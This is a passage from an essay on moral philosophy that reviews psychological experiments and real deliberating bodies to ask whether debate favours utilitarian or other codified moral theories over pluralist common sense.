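Delegates also have to deal with other people's reasons, and experiments on the effects of reasoning have produced conflicting results. The best-known evidence that reasoning makes people more utilitarian comes from a 2012 paper by Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Joshua Greene. In one experiment, people who first solved three puzzles with tempting wrong answers gave more utilitarian verdicts on moral dilemmas than people who did the puzzles afterwards. In another, participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending incest between the siblings Julie and Mark. The strong argument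 was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which were not a concern because the siblings used contraception. People were more accepting after reading the strong argument than the weak one, but only if they had to think for a couple of minutes before answering.

That looks like a small example of step 2, since the better argument persuaded people once they had time to consider it. But Jan Herec and colleagues published two preregistered replications in 2022, and *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) cites them as evidence that intuition drives moral judgment instead. The original result therefore deserves little weight.

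Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel found in 2015 that a single case can move people away from utilitarianism. Their participants largely endorsed the principle that one should do whatever saves the most lives. The experimenters then presented a dilemma in which a surgeon could save several patients by killing one person for the organs. Nearly everyone thought this wrong, and afterwards they endorsed the principle less strongly, even when asked again several hours later. Their intuition about the case weakened their support for an explicit principle without anyone formulating a rival. This is the best experimental evidence that being easy to state also makes a view easy to refute, and it counts against the claim that reflection always favours utilitarians. It is weaker evidence about codification in general, because the example would not have undermined the principle "never kill an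 innocent person".

In a study by Matthew Stanley and colleagues (2018), however, most people kept their first answer to a moral dilemma, whichever reasons they read. Participants chose between two options and then read reasons for their own choice, for the other option, or for both. People who read only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. The first answer predicted the final one far better than the reasons did, partly because people rated reasons for their own side as better. If delegates behave like this, the 5% conversion rate in the toy model may be too high, at least for a single round, and the gap between the two sides' rates could be tiny.

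People sometimes do shift when the reasons come from an AI, but perhaps not because of the reasons. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found in 2023 that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about sacrificing one person to save five, and that users' judgments tended to follow whichever advice they saw. In a further experiment, reported in 2025, people followed advice without a justification as readily as advice with one. This was also true when the advice supposedly came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suspect that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, a fluent AI delegate could gain influence just by having a definite answer. That would still favour theories that always produce a verdict, but not through the influence of argument that step 2 describes.

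All these experiments were over within a day, and most lasted minutes. Oktar and colleagues followed 137 Princeton students through a semester of introductory moral philosophy and compared them with 62 students who weren't taking the course. At the start and end of term, the students rated the morality of actions such as eating meat, having an abortion and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. They also rated how much each judgment relied on intuition and how much on deliberation. The analysis covered twelve issues that came up in the course. The philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point further on a seven-point scale than the other students' views, and the philosophy students were more likely to switch sides on an issue.

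The philosophy students came to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition, but surprisingly, only the decline in intuition was associated with changes in their views. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence instead. The largest changes occurred among students who went from trusting their intuitions heavily to hardly trusting them. Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments change people's views mainly by giving them reasons to doubt their intuitions.

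If that is right, prolonged debate threatens pluralists more than systematic theorists. A utilitarian who loses faith in her intuitions about footbridges still has a principle to fall back on, whereas a common-sense delegate who loses faith in her intuitions loses most of her evidence. Oktar and colleagues don't say this, and their results don't establish it, because they analysed how far views moved and not in which direction. The two issues on which views moved most, meat and luxury spending, are ones on which utilitarians have famous arguments, but the initial consensus on both gave way to disagreement, not to a new consensus. Views on abortion barely moved. The students had also chosen their courses, so something other than the teaching may explain part of the difference. Telling people to distrust their intuitions doesn't seem to be enough either. Half the philosophy students spent part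 of their weekly discussions reflecting on how intuition can bias judgment, with almost no detectable effect.

Evidence on direction has to come from other studies. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned more than a thousand students to classes on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. That is a large difference for an article, an optional video and one discussion. But the meat group had heard a case for one conclusion, and no delegate with equal time to prepare had argued the other side.

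### Measuring an unfair advantage without knowing the right answer

The person who disowned the contact principle had either corrected an error or been talked out of something true, and his answers would be the same either way. Every experiment on moral judgment has this problem. Psychologists can find out which principles people can state, and whether stating them or hearing arguments changes their verdicts. They can therefore test steps 1 and 2 in individuals, but not step 3.

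Researchers could still learn more about steps 1 and 2, since none of these experiments combines them. They could take the three principles that Cushman and colleagues studied, have people defend their ratings against a critic, and see whether the principle about means loses more support than the one about actions. If articulability matters as the worry supposes, the principle about means should lose more, because people find it much harder to state.

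An experiment could also estimate how much of an argument's effect is due to skill. One group would get the best available case for a conclusion, another would get an equally skilled case for the opposite conclusion, and researchers would measure how far each group's views shift. If both shift equally far, being persuaded is little evidence of which side is right. It would be hard to make the two cases equally skilled without assuming that they are equally good.

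## Experiments on groups that deliberate

Discussion can change a group's verdict by giving members reasons they hadn't thought of or by showing them what everyone else thinks. Only the first is influence through argument. Social psychologists have tried to separate the two since the 1970s, when they wanted to know why discussion often makes groups more extreme, an effect called group polarisation. For example, if most members of a committee mildly favour a risky investment, they will usually favour it more strongly after discussing it.

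### How arguments move a group

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained polarisation with persuasive arguments theory. They supposed that each person knows only some of the arguments for and against each option, and leans towards the option they support. In a discussion, people share the arguments they know. An argument moves a listener if she finds it convincing and hasn't heard it before, so the group shifts towards the side with more convincing arguments that some members haven't yet heard.

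Suppose three castaways on the desert island all know the same two arguments for equal shares, and each also knows a different argument for giving the fishers extra food. If all the arguments are equally strong, each castaway starts out favouring equal shares by two to one. After they talk, each knows two arguments for equal shares and three for extra food, so all three change sides, even if none of them is a better speaker than the others.

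Burnstein and Vinokur's account suggests one reason why common sense might do badly in debate, though they weren't writing about moral theories. Everyone already knows that gratitude and fairness matter, so a delegate who reminds the others of this tells them nothing new. A calculation that nobody else has done is new to them, but so is an unfamiliar fact about the case. A common-sense delegate who knows that the oldest castaway gave away her water has an argument the others lack.

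The main rival explanation is social comparison. People like to hold the approved view at least as firmly as those around them, so once they discover which way the group leans, they lean further. When most members start on the same side, both theories predict the same result. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, by Vinokur and Burnstein, reports two experiments with 455 students that separated the theories by forming groups with two camps of similar size. If comparison drives the change, each camp should move towards its own extreme, but if arguments drive it, the camps should move closer together because each hears the other's case. The camps moved much closer together, though less on the more popular topics, where people had presumably heard most of the arguments before. The groups as a whole also became slightly more extreme.

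A parliament of delegates is a divided group of this kind, so the result gives some hope that debate will narrow disagreement there. But the theory suggests that the camps will meet closer to the side with more new things to say, not necessarily in the middle.

Arguments probably don't fully explain polarisation. Burnstein and Vinokur held that they do in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), but their critics Sanders and Baron thought that social comparison gives people the motive to shift and arguments only make the shift easier. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (1995), Brauer, Judd and Gliner found that part of the effect comes from people repeating their own opinions. A delegate who has to state her position ten times may therefore become surer of it without hearing anything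 new. Deliberation doesn't always polarise people, and it moderated their preferences in *Deliberation in group decisions*, where Jachimowicz and Puppe had like-minded and mixed groups divide money over three rounds.

### Juries that punish more after talking

The best-known case in which one side seemed to have more persuasive arguments comes from a study of punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Schkade and Kahneman (2000) recruited more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service and formed over 500 mock juries. Jurors recorded their own judgments before deliberating, and the sums juries then agreed on were systematically higher than those their median members had favoured. Sunstein and colleagues call this the severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a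 higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one.

This is close to what the worry about delegates predicts. Nobody knows the correct award, but the jurors' earlier judgments provide a benchmark, and discussion moved juries away from it in one direction. That shift doesn't prove that arguments caused it. Suppose six jurors favour nothing, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000 and $5 million. The median is $250,000, but the average is just over $1 million because of the one very high figure. If the jurors average their figures, the award will be about four times the median even if nobody persuades anyone. But averaging can't explain the whole shift, because in about a quarter of the juries the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had started with.

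Some juries rated how severely the defendant deserved punishment instead of naming a sum. Discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which is ordinary polarisation. Arguments for leniency evidently worked when the jurors were already inclined to be lenient. So the advantage of severity seems to depend on the question, and asking for dollars favours the side that wants more. This may be because a dollar scale has no upper limit, so a juror who wants to be tough can always argue that the company could afford to pay more. Delegates might likewise find that a view's advantage changes when the chair asks "How much should we spend?" instead of "Is this permissible?"

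Deliberation also made the dollar awards more erratic, which counts against the hope that exchanging reasons will at least cancel out individual quirks.

### The utilitarian shift

*Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) tested more directly how discussion affects judgments about moral dilemmas. Participants judged dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), gives the fullest account.

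In the first experiment, 73 people in Munich read sixteen stories. Half were sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone harms one person to save several. The researchers wrote the other half themselves, partly because most sacrificial dilemmas are far from ordinary life. In one of these new stories, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany but stays silent because exposing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. In every story, the main character broke a moral norm to benefit a larger number of people, and participants rated the action from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). They then discussed eight stories in groups, with three minutes to agree on a rating for each.

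The groups' ratings averaged 4.25, slightly higher than the same people's earlier private ratings of the stories, which averaged just under 4. The groups' most utilitarian members had a higher average, 4.76. Curseu, Fodor and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, found the same pattern among 221 people who judged ten dilemmas. Groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less so than their most utilitarian one.

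Keshmirian and colleagues considered three possible effects of being in a group. People might show off their principles, which would make groups less utilitarian. They might persuade one another by reasoning, which would make them more utilitarian both in the group and afterwards. Or being in a group might relieve the stress of approving something unpleasant, which would make people more utilitarian, but the change should fade once they were alone again. The change had vanished in the private ratings after the discussion. By one statistical measure, the data were about sixteen times as likely if private opinions had stayed the same as if they had changed.

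This counts against persuasion as the explanation, and so against the simplest reading of step 2, that influence comes from argument. If good utilitarian arguments had convinced people, at least some should have stayed convinced for the rest of the session. The researchers concluded that members had gone along with a verdict they didn't necessarily accept.

In the second experiment, 70 people met by video call and filled in an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. The average rating in their moral judgments rose from 3.87 alone to 4.11 in the group, then slipped to 4.01 when they were alone again. Anxiety was lower after the group stage than after the first private one, which fits the idea that company reduces stress. But anxiety was lowest after the last private stage, so if lower stress made people more utilitarian, they should have been most utilitarian then, and they weren't. Keshmirian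 suggests that the calming effect of the group carried over, but leaves open why it didn't affect the judgments. Anxiety may also have fallen because participants were getting used to the task. The experiment can't rule this out, since nobody answered the questionnaire three times without a discussion in between. The researchers also hadn't registered the stress explanation as a hypothesis in advance.

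The second experiment also gives less clear evidence about persuasion than the first. The final private ratings fell between the initial private ratings and the group's ratings and didn't differ significantly from either, so a small lasting change is possible.

Even the first experiment is compatible with an argumentative advantage. Like the students Royzman and colleagues interviewed, members of a discussion group might drop objections they still believe in. Someone who feels that the journalist betrayed her profession, but can't say why that matters more than 10,000 jobs, may agree to a 5 and return to her original 3 in private. The better-defended view would then have shaped the group's decision without changing anyone's mind. Nobody has shown that this happened, and checking would require analyzing what people said, which Keshmirian recommends for future work. If it did happen, it would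 matter a great deal whether delegates vote openly or in secret.

### More concern for outcomes or less for rules

A person may approve of killing one to save five because she cares about the five or because killing doesn't trouble her much. *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, by Gawronski, Ng and Dale, illustrates the difference with psychopathy. People who score high on measures of psychopathy approve of sacrificial killings more often, which makes them look like utilitarians. More careful tests show that they are less sensitive than other people both to norms and to how much good an action does.

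Those tests use a model with three quantities. C is the probability that someone judges by the consequences. If she doesn't, N is the probability that she follows the relevant moral norm. If she does neither, I is the probability that she prefers doing nothing to doing something. In a standard dilemma, where a norm forbids the act but the benefits exceed the costs, the probability that she approves is

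C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Suppose that for people judging alone, C is 0.2, N is 0.4 and I is 0.5, so they approve 44% of the time. Approval rises to 58% if a discussion raises C to 0.4, but also if it leaves C unchanged and lowers N to 0.05. These two changes look identical in a standard dilemma, though they are very different morally.

To tell whether a group cares more about consequences or has stopped caring about norms, researchers add dilemmas in which the forbidden act does more harm than good. On the same invented figures, people alone approve of such acts 24% of the time. A group that cares more about consequences would approve 18% of the time, while a group that has stopped caring about norms would approve 38% of the time. The researchers also use dilemmas in which a norm requires action, so that a general reluctance to act isn't mistaken for respect for norms.

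Rokosz and colleagues applied this method to groups in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025). They found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, with no difference in sensitivity to norms or in reluctance to act. That is hard to square with the stress explanation. If company made it easier to break a rule, sensitivity to norms should have fallen, and one earlier experiment had found that putting people under stress raises it. (Groups of language models shift too, but *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* traces this to weaker sensitivity to norms or to greater impartiality.)

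A utilitarian could welcome the finding, since it suggests that groups pay closer attention to what an act achieves and don't just become callous. It also fits persuasive arguments theory, because the number of people an act would save is easy to bring up in a discussion. But in this model, norms can decide fewer cases even if sensitivity to norms stays the same. In the example, people judging alone follow the norm in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of their judgments. When C doubles and N stays the same, that share falls to 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. A delegate for duties would have lost a quarter of her influence.

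### Groups that did not become more utilitarian

Other researchers have looked for the utilitarian shift and not found it. Germar's 2025 conference talk, *Compromising on Moral Issues*, described two preregistered studies in which people judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. Participants rated how acceptable and how morally required the utilitarian and deontological options each were. In groups, they rated both options as more acceptable and less required. The groups had settled on the most that everyone could agree to, which was that either option was acceptable.

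This may also explain part of what Keshmirian and colleagues found. Their participants rated how acceptable it was to break a norm for the greater good, but not how acceptable the alternative was. If discussion makes people more permissive about everything, those ratings will rise even if nobody has become more utilitarian. The results of Rokosz and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because a more permissive group should also have tolerated harmful acts that did little good.

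Growing permissiveness would disadvantage systematic theories more than pluralism. A utilitarian thinks saving the five is required, and a strict Kantian thinks killing the one is forbidden. A verdict that both choices are acceptable contradicts both views, but a pluralist who finds the case finely balanced could accept it.

Germar also found that groups moved towards the opinion most of their members already held and that, unlike in the first Munich experiment, people's private judgments changed afterwards. The two teams used different dilemmas and scales, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. The movement towards the majority suggests that whether a group becomes more utilitarian may depend largely on who is in it. Keshmirian likewise found that groups tended to follow their members' initial leanings, but Curseu and colleagues found no significant effect of majority influence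 and some effect of dissenting minorities.

In some studies, discussion has made people less utilitarian. Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 people in Japan for a quick answer, a considered answer and an answer after group discussion. The share of utilitarian judgments fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%. Most of the fall came before the discussion, so discussion can't explain all of it. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, adults chose the utilitarian option less often in groups than alone. The adolescents' totals barely changed, because about as many switched to the utilitarian option as switched away from it.

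Culture may be one reason for the conflicting results, as the Japanese researchers suggest. Another may be that people worry about how they will look. Gawronski and colleagues report that people who refuse to sacrifice one person for five strike others as warmer and of better character, while those who accept the sacrifice seem more competent. A utilitarian may therefore keep quiet in a group that values warmth, however good her arguments are. But when Keshmirian and colleagues asked participants how they thought they had come across, the answers were not significantly related to how utilitarian the groups were.

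### Dividing money

Dilemmas about killing set one explicit principle against another, with few options in between. People deciding how to divide money can choose among several principles, and discussion of these decisions has produced the clearest case of lasting persuasion.

Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021), in *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions*, had 322 people choose how to divide money among three strangers. In each problem, one option had the highest total, one was the most equal and one gave the most to whoever got least, a rule known as maximin. For example, the options might be 200, 1,350 and 1,950 yen (highest total); 500, 750 and 800 yen (most equal); and 600, 700 and 1,300 yen (maximin). Here, the lowest payment is 100 yen smaller in the most equal option than in the maximin option.

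An earlier report, *Deliberation Enhances Endorsements of the "Maximin" Allocation* (Ueshima and Kameda, 2019), describes the procedure. Students at Hokkaido University made forty such choices alone. Some then discussed a few of the problems in pairs and had to agree on an answer, while others reconsidered the same number alone. Afterwards everyone made the forty choices again. Students who had talked to a partner chose maximin more often and equality less often than before, including on problems they hadn't discussed. Those who had reflected alone showed no such change. The change among the paired students had lasted when the researchers contacted some of them five months later.

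The conversations help to explain why. In one pair, a student who had been choosing the most equal option admitted to making exceptions, out of pity, when the poorest person would get under 200 yen. The partner had been looking at the lowest amount all along. Ueshima and Kameda found that mentioning the lowest amount and the degree of inequality one after the other, as people do when they compare them, predicted a change of mind, while talking about the lowest amount in itself did not. They think that many students had chosen equality as a rough way of protecting the poorest, and saw in conversation that the most equal option isn't always the best one for the poorest person.

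This is the kind of influence through argument that step 2 describes, since it was private, lasted, and carried over to new cases. But it didn't favour the largest total. Articulability is also an unlikely explanation for maximin's success, because "make the shares as equal as possible" is just as easy to say. If Ueshima and colleagues are right about what the students cared about, the maximin side won because its argument fitted the listeners' values better, which most people would call a deserved advantage.

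Discussion has also pushed people towards equality. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) let groups exchange written messages for ten minutes about how to distribute money. After this non-binding discussion, people's preferences were significantly more egalitarian. Ferreira and colleagues attribute most of the change among participants who stood to lose money from equality to identification with the group. Persuasion and comparison with others seemed to explain the change among those whose own payment didn't depend on the outcome. Delegates who decide for other people are more like the participants with no money at stake.

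The experiments that look most like a small moral parliament date from the 1980s, when the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland choose a principle for distributing income. The students could maximise the average income, maximise the lowest income, or maximise the average subject to either a guaranteed floor or a limit on the gap between top and bottom. They knew that the researchers would then assign each of them an income class at random and pay them according to the group's chosen principle. Rawls had argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average.

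Both philosophers had explicit and well-known arguments, but most groups followed neither. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports that more than three quarters of the groups chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed floor. About one in eight chose to maximise average income alone, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income.

The rule they preferred combines average income and lowest income, and leaves the balance to judgment. Suppose society A has an average income of $30,000 and a lowest income of $6,000, B has $27,000 and $12,000, and C has $20,000 and $14,000. With a floor of $5,000, the rule selects A. With a floor of $10,000 it selects B, and with a floor of $13,000 it selects C. A group that has agreed on the rule still has to choose a floor, with no further principle to guide it. The members chose one by talking it over, much as a pluralist would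 recommend.

This is probably the best evidence that ordinary people who deliberate don't simply adopt the purest theory. Still, many of the students had ranked the mixed rule first before the discussion, so the result mostly reflects what they already wanted. The groups also had to agree unanimously, which favours compromise. Nor does the result necessarily count against utilitarianism, because an extra thousand dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a guaranteed floor may well produce more well-being than the highest average income. The same applies to the Japanese experiments, in which the "utilitarian" option was the one with the most yen.

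### From discussion groups to delegates

These experiments give only weak support to the claim that deliberation favours utilitarianism. Several teams have found groups more utilitarian than their members in dilemmas about harming a few to help many, but the increase was small where they reported its size, and others have found no change or the opposite. In the one clear case of lasting persuasion, people moved towards favouring the worst-off. The broader claim, that deliberation favours any codified view, has hardly been tested. Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered four explicit principles, and Ueshima and colleagues offered three allocations that each followed a simple rule, so no group could choose to decide each case on its merits.

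Sacrificial dilemmas are also a narrow test of utilitarianism. Utilitarians hold that people should give much more to distant strangers, and many think animal suffering counts as much as similar human suffering. Someone can approve of pushing a man off a footbridge but reject both views. Gawronski and colleagues add that many of the scenarios are so far-fetched that participants find them funny. Delegates would treat a decision about real patients more seriously.

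The most important difference between these experiments and a parliament is that no participant had to speak for a moral view. Participants spoke for themselves, could change their minds, and had reputations to protect. A delegate with an assigned role can recommend a harsh but beneficial plan without seeming heartless, because everyone knows it's her job. Utilitarian arguments might therefore have more influence than they had in Munich or Japan, since people would no longer hold back from making them. But the other delegates also know that she would have defended the plan whatever she thought of it, so they may discount what she says. It isn't known which effect is larger.

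Assigning roles would also change which arguments a group hears. According to persuasive arguments theory, a group's views shift because its members happen to know different things. In a group of students, neither side has prepared, but a delegate who has studied her tradition brings many arguments the others haven't heard. If utilitarians have the most arguments to draw on, a three-minute discussion among students who have read none of them will understate how much a well-read utilitarian delegate could influence the group.

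## The record of real deliberating bodies

Unlike the discussion groups in Munich, some real bodies have argued about moral questions for years, with members who knew the arguments well. If explicit argument steadily persuades people to adopt systematic theories, the effect should be largest in these bodies.

### Professional philosophers

Moral philosophers have argued about utilitarianism for well over a century, and most of them have not become utilitarians. The consensus that Rashdall reported in 1902 has clearly gone. In 2020, 1,785 professional philosophers, mainly in English-speaking countries, completed a survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. Of those who answered its question on normative ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, and they could endorse more than one. Consequentialism is the family of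 views on which only results make an act right or wrong. Utilitarianism is its best-known member, but some consequentialists aren't utilitarians, so the utilitarian share must be below 31%.

The surveys also allow a comparison over time. The table lists philosophers under an answer only if they endorsed that answer alone, and puts everyone else under "other". The first two columns cover similar groups of leading departments, and the last two cover the philosophers who answered both times.

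| Answer | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Other | 32.3% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 36.8% |

The last two columns are more useful because they cover the same people. Over eleven years, consequentialism lost nearly six percentage points among them. Part of this drop is probably an artefact, since the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several views at once, but virtue ethics gained despite the same change. Philosophers' views have shown nothing like the steady drift in the toy model of persuasion, which suggests that conversion rates are close to equal when every side has able advocates.

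Consequentialism could still have an advantage without winning a majority. Nobody knows what share of philosophers would be consequentialists if all views were equally easy to argue for. If it would be 10%, the actual 31% is a large surplus. Pluralist philosophers also have no deadline, get credit for new counterexamples and have had defenders as skilled as Ross and Williams, while a common-sense delegate on a committee may have none of these benefits.

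The survey provides less evidence about the broader claim that deliberation favours codified views. It had no separate option for pluralism. Thirty-one philosophers wrote in "pluralism" and 23 "particularism", while 15% of respondents gave a combined answer. On a separate question about moral principles, 46% chose generalism (roughly, the view that morality rests on general principles) and 29% chose particularism. That is some support for the codified side, but a generalist can accept seven principles with no ranking, as Ross did, so the figure doesn't measure belief in a single overriding principle.

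Philosophers' verdicts on cases are further from utilitarianism than their theories are. In 2020, 63% said they would divert the trolley to save five people, but only 22% would push the man off the footbridge, and 56% would not. Many philosophers therefore treat the two cases differently, though they don't agree on a justification. Philosophers' verdicts also depended on the order of the questions. Among those who refused to push, 33% also refused to divert the trolley if they had seen the footbridge case first, compared with 16% if they had seen it second.

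On single issues, utilitarians may have had more success. About 45% of the philosophers thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, far above the share of vegetarians in any Western country. Singer has argued against eating meat since the 1970s, but so have Regan and others who reject utilitarianism. Success on single issues matters because delegates vote on decisions and seldom on theories, so a utilitarian delegate can win a series of votes without converting anyone to utilitarianism.

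### Effective altruists

In a 2019 survey by Rethink Charity, a nonprofit within the effective altruism movement, 80.7% identified with consequentialism, mostly of the utilitarian kind, when given four preset answers. The survey counted only people who said they subscribed to the movement's basic ideas and could loosely call themselves effective altruists, which left 2,513 respondents. Rethink Charity warns that nobody has a sampling frame known to be representative, and that readers of the movement's own media were more likely to take part.

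This community prizes explicit reasoning, which may have persuaded some members to become consequentialists, but a simpler explanation for their large share is that consequentialists are more likely to join. If recruits came from a population that was 31% consequentialist, the same share as in philosophy, and nobody ever changed their mind, consequentialists would have to be about nine times as likely to join as everyone else to make up 80.7% of the members. That isn't far-fetched, given the movement's aim. If recruits came from the general public, where consequentialists are presumably rarer, the ratio would have to be much higher, which makes it more likely that persuasion played a part.

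Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) make a comparison that helps a little in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*. They gave moral questionnaires to 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 demographically similar members of the general public. Both groups of altruists agreed more strongly than the public that people should help others impartially. The effective altruists were also more willing to accept harming a few people to benefit many, and gave less weight to reciprocity, deference and family loyalty than the other two groups did.

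The organ donors had become unusually impartial without sharing a philosophy, so people don't need an articulate theory to adopt that part of utilitarianism. The acceptance of harm and the lower regard for family and reciprocity could have arisen because a theory led people to discount considerations it has no place for, or because the theory appealed to people who had never cared much about them. Law and colleagues questioned everyone only once, so their results fit either explanation.

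Changes in people's priorities are better evidence of persuasion. Rethink Priorities' analysis of the same 2019 survey reports that 42% of respondents had changed the cause they focused on since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and preventing catastrophes. So nearly a quarter of all respondents had shifted towards a cause whose case rests heavily on an explicit argument about how many people might live in the future. Global poverty lost support even though relatives of hungry people could tell stories to support work on it. Still, people may have changed cause because they learned new facts, because jobs and prestige had moved, or because their friends had changed. The survey also missed anyone who found the arguments repellent and left.

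### The National Commission

Unlike philosophers and effective altruists, some bodies have to reach a joint decision. The best-known account of such a body comes from the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Congress set it up in 1974 after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left hundreds of Black men's syphilis untreated. Its eleven members included doctors, lawyers, scientists and ethicists, both religious and secular. They had to recommend rules for research on fetuses, children, prisoners and people with mental impairments.

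Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the Commission, described in 1981 how its members reached agreement. Benjamin (1995) quotes his account at length in *The Value of Consensus*. The commissioners usually agreed on what to recommend, often in some detail, but in Toulmin's words "they could not agree why they agreed about it". When they asked which principles justified a recommendation, the Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones.

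Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, built a theory of moral reasoning on this experience. Their book *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) defends casuistry, the old practice of settling hard cases by comparing them with clear ones. They hold that people first understand morality through typical examples of cruelty or fairness that even a child can recognise, and that principles come later.

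Suppose a commission has to decide whether researchers may take a blood sample from a healthy child. Everyone agrees that researchers may ask the child to solve a puzzle but may not infect the child with hepatitis. The members then ask which of these the blood sample more closely resembles. It hurts a little and does no lasting harm, so most would place it near the puzzle. A spinal tap hurts more and carries some risk, so they would place it closer to the hepatitis infection. A member who thinks in terms of total well-being and one who thinks in terms of children's rights can both make these comparisons and agree on the blood sample without conceding anything.

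In a 2004 interview with HHS, the US health department, Toulmin described a case in which one familiar example was enough to defeat a simple, explicit rule. A young lawyer from New York told a public hearing that all research on children was unacceptable. Afterwards the commissioners said they had to find a way of "decriminalizing Piaget", the Swiss psychologist who had studied how children think largely by talking to them and watching them play.

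If the account is accurate, it counts against step 2, because a group of able people debated for nearly four years and systematic argument seems to have settled little. It also offers pluralists some hope, since people can follow and check a comparison of cases without needing a master rule. DeGrazia's examples of argument without theory support the same conclusion.

But this is a participant's account, and both Jonsen and Toulmin were using the Commission as their main modern example in an argument for casuistry. Toulmin's memory may also have been unreliable by the 2004 interview, where he described the Tuskegee study as a series of injections with cancerous substances, apparently confusing it with a different scandal. The 1981 account was much closer to the events. The commissioners also did not agree on everything. The law professor David Louisell dissented from part of the report on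 fetuses because it allowed research on fetuses that were about to be aborted, even when the research had no medical benefit for them.

Others who knew the Commission's work describe it differently. Beauchamp, who was its staff philosopher and favours a principles-based approach to ethics, writes that it "struggled with principles" from 1974 onwards. The National Academies paper on public moral discourse argues that ethics commissions reason in fundamentally the same way as moral philosophers, once one understands the philosophers' method properly. Many philosophers also adjust principles and cases to fit each other, so the same meeting could look like casuistry to Toulmin and like philosophy to Beauchamp.

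### What the Commission wrote down

The Commission's most influential product was *The Belmont Report* (National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, 1978), a short statement of three principles that grew out of a four-day meeting in February 1976 and the monthly discussions around it. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide for themselves whether to take part, and to protect those who can't. Beneficence requires them to avoid harm and to make the balance of benefits and risks as good as possible. Justice requires them to choose subjects fairly, so that the burdens don't fall on people merely because they are easy to recruit. The report doesn't rank the three principles, and its covering letter says that they can't always settle a particular problem beyond dispute.

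The Belmont Report is pluralist. A utilitarian would have derived its other principles from beneficence, and a strict Kantian would have put respect for persons first. Suppose a vaccine trial would save more lives if the researchers didn't tell participants about a small risk. Withholding that information would serve beneficence but violate respect for persons. The report lists both principles and leaves the reader to weigh them. Research ethics committees across the United States have worked this way for decades, so an institution can evidently function without a principle that overrides the rest.

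The same document can also serve as evidence that deliberation favours codified views. The commissioners had judged particular kinds of research, starting with fetuses, before they wrote their principles down, and later committees inherited the principles. Some of the original judgment may have been lost. Toulmin thought so, and told HHS that the commissioners were "too easily satisfied" with the formulation of the principles and hadn't looked hard enough at how to balance them. But this doesn't show that discussion drove them to codify, because Congress had instructed them to identify the basic principles of research ethics.

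### Pressure to agree

Commissions also have a reason to avoid systematic theories that is unrelated to the quality of the arguments. Benjamin cites Morris Abram, who chaired a later US commission on medical ethics, and the lawyer Susan Wolf. They point out that a commission can only persuade, and that it persuades nobody unless its members are nearly unanimous. Vague wording is then valuable because everyone can sign it, and a member who insists on the right theory gets in the way of agreement.

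This happened when Abram's commission considered access to health care. Its staff wanted to say that people have a right to care, but most commissioners didn't, and the final report referred instead to society's obligation to provide access. The staff's position seems to have lost because it was explicit enough to divide people. Critics complained that the compromise took a powerful political term away from the poor. The philosopher Baruch Brody thought the commission should have been more philosophical, setting out rival theories of justice and their implications and asking the public to choose.

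But unanimity doesn't always help the pluralist. The British committee on fertility treatment and embryo research, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, was divided between members who thought an embryo had the same status as an adult and members impressed by what research could do for infertility and congenital disease. Its majority recommended allowing research up to fourteen days after fertilisation and forbidding it afterwards. Benjamin treats this as a compromise in which each side got part of what it wanted. But Warnock explained that the benefits had been so great that research "had to be permitted", and her reason for this was partly utilitarian. So the utilitarian argument prevailed on whether to allow research at all, and the other side got a limit in the form of a number that any inspector can check.

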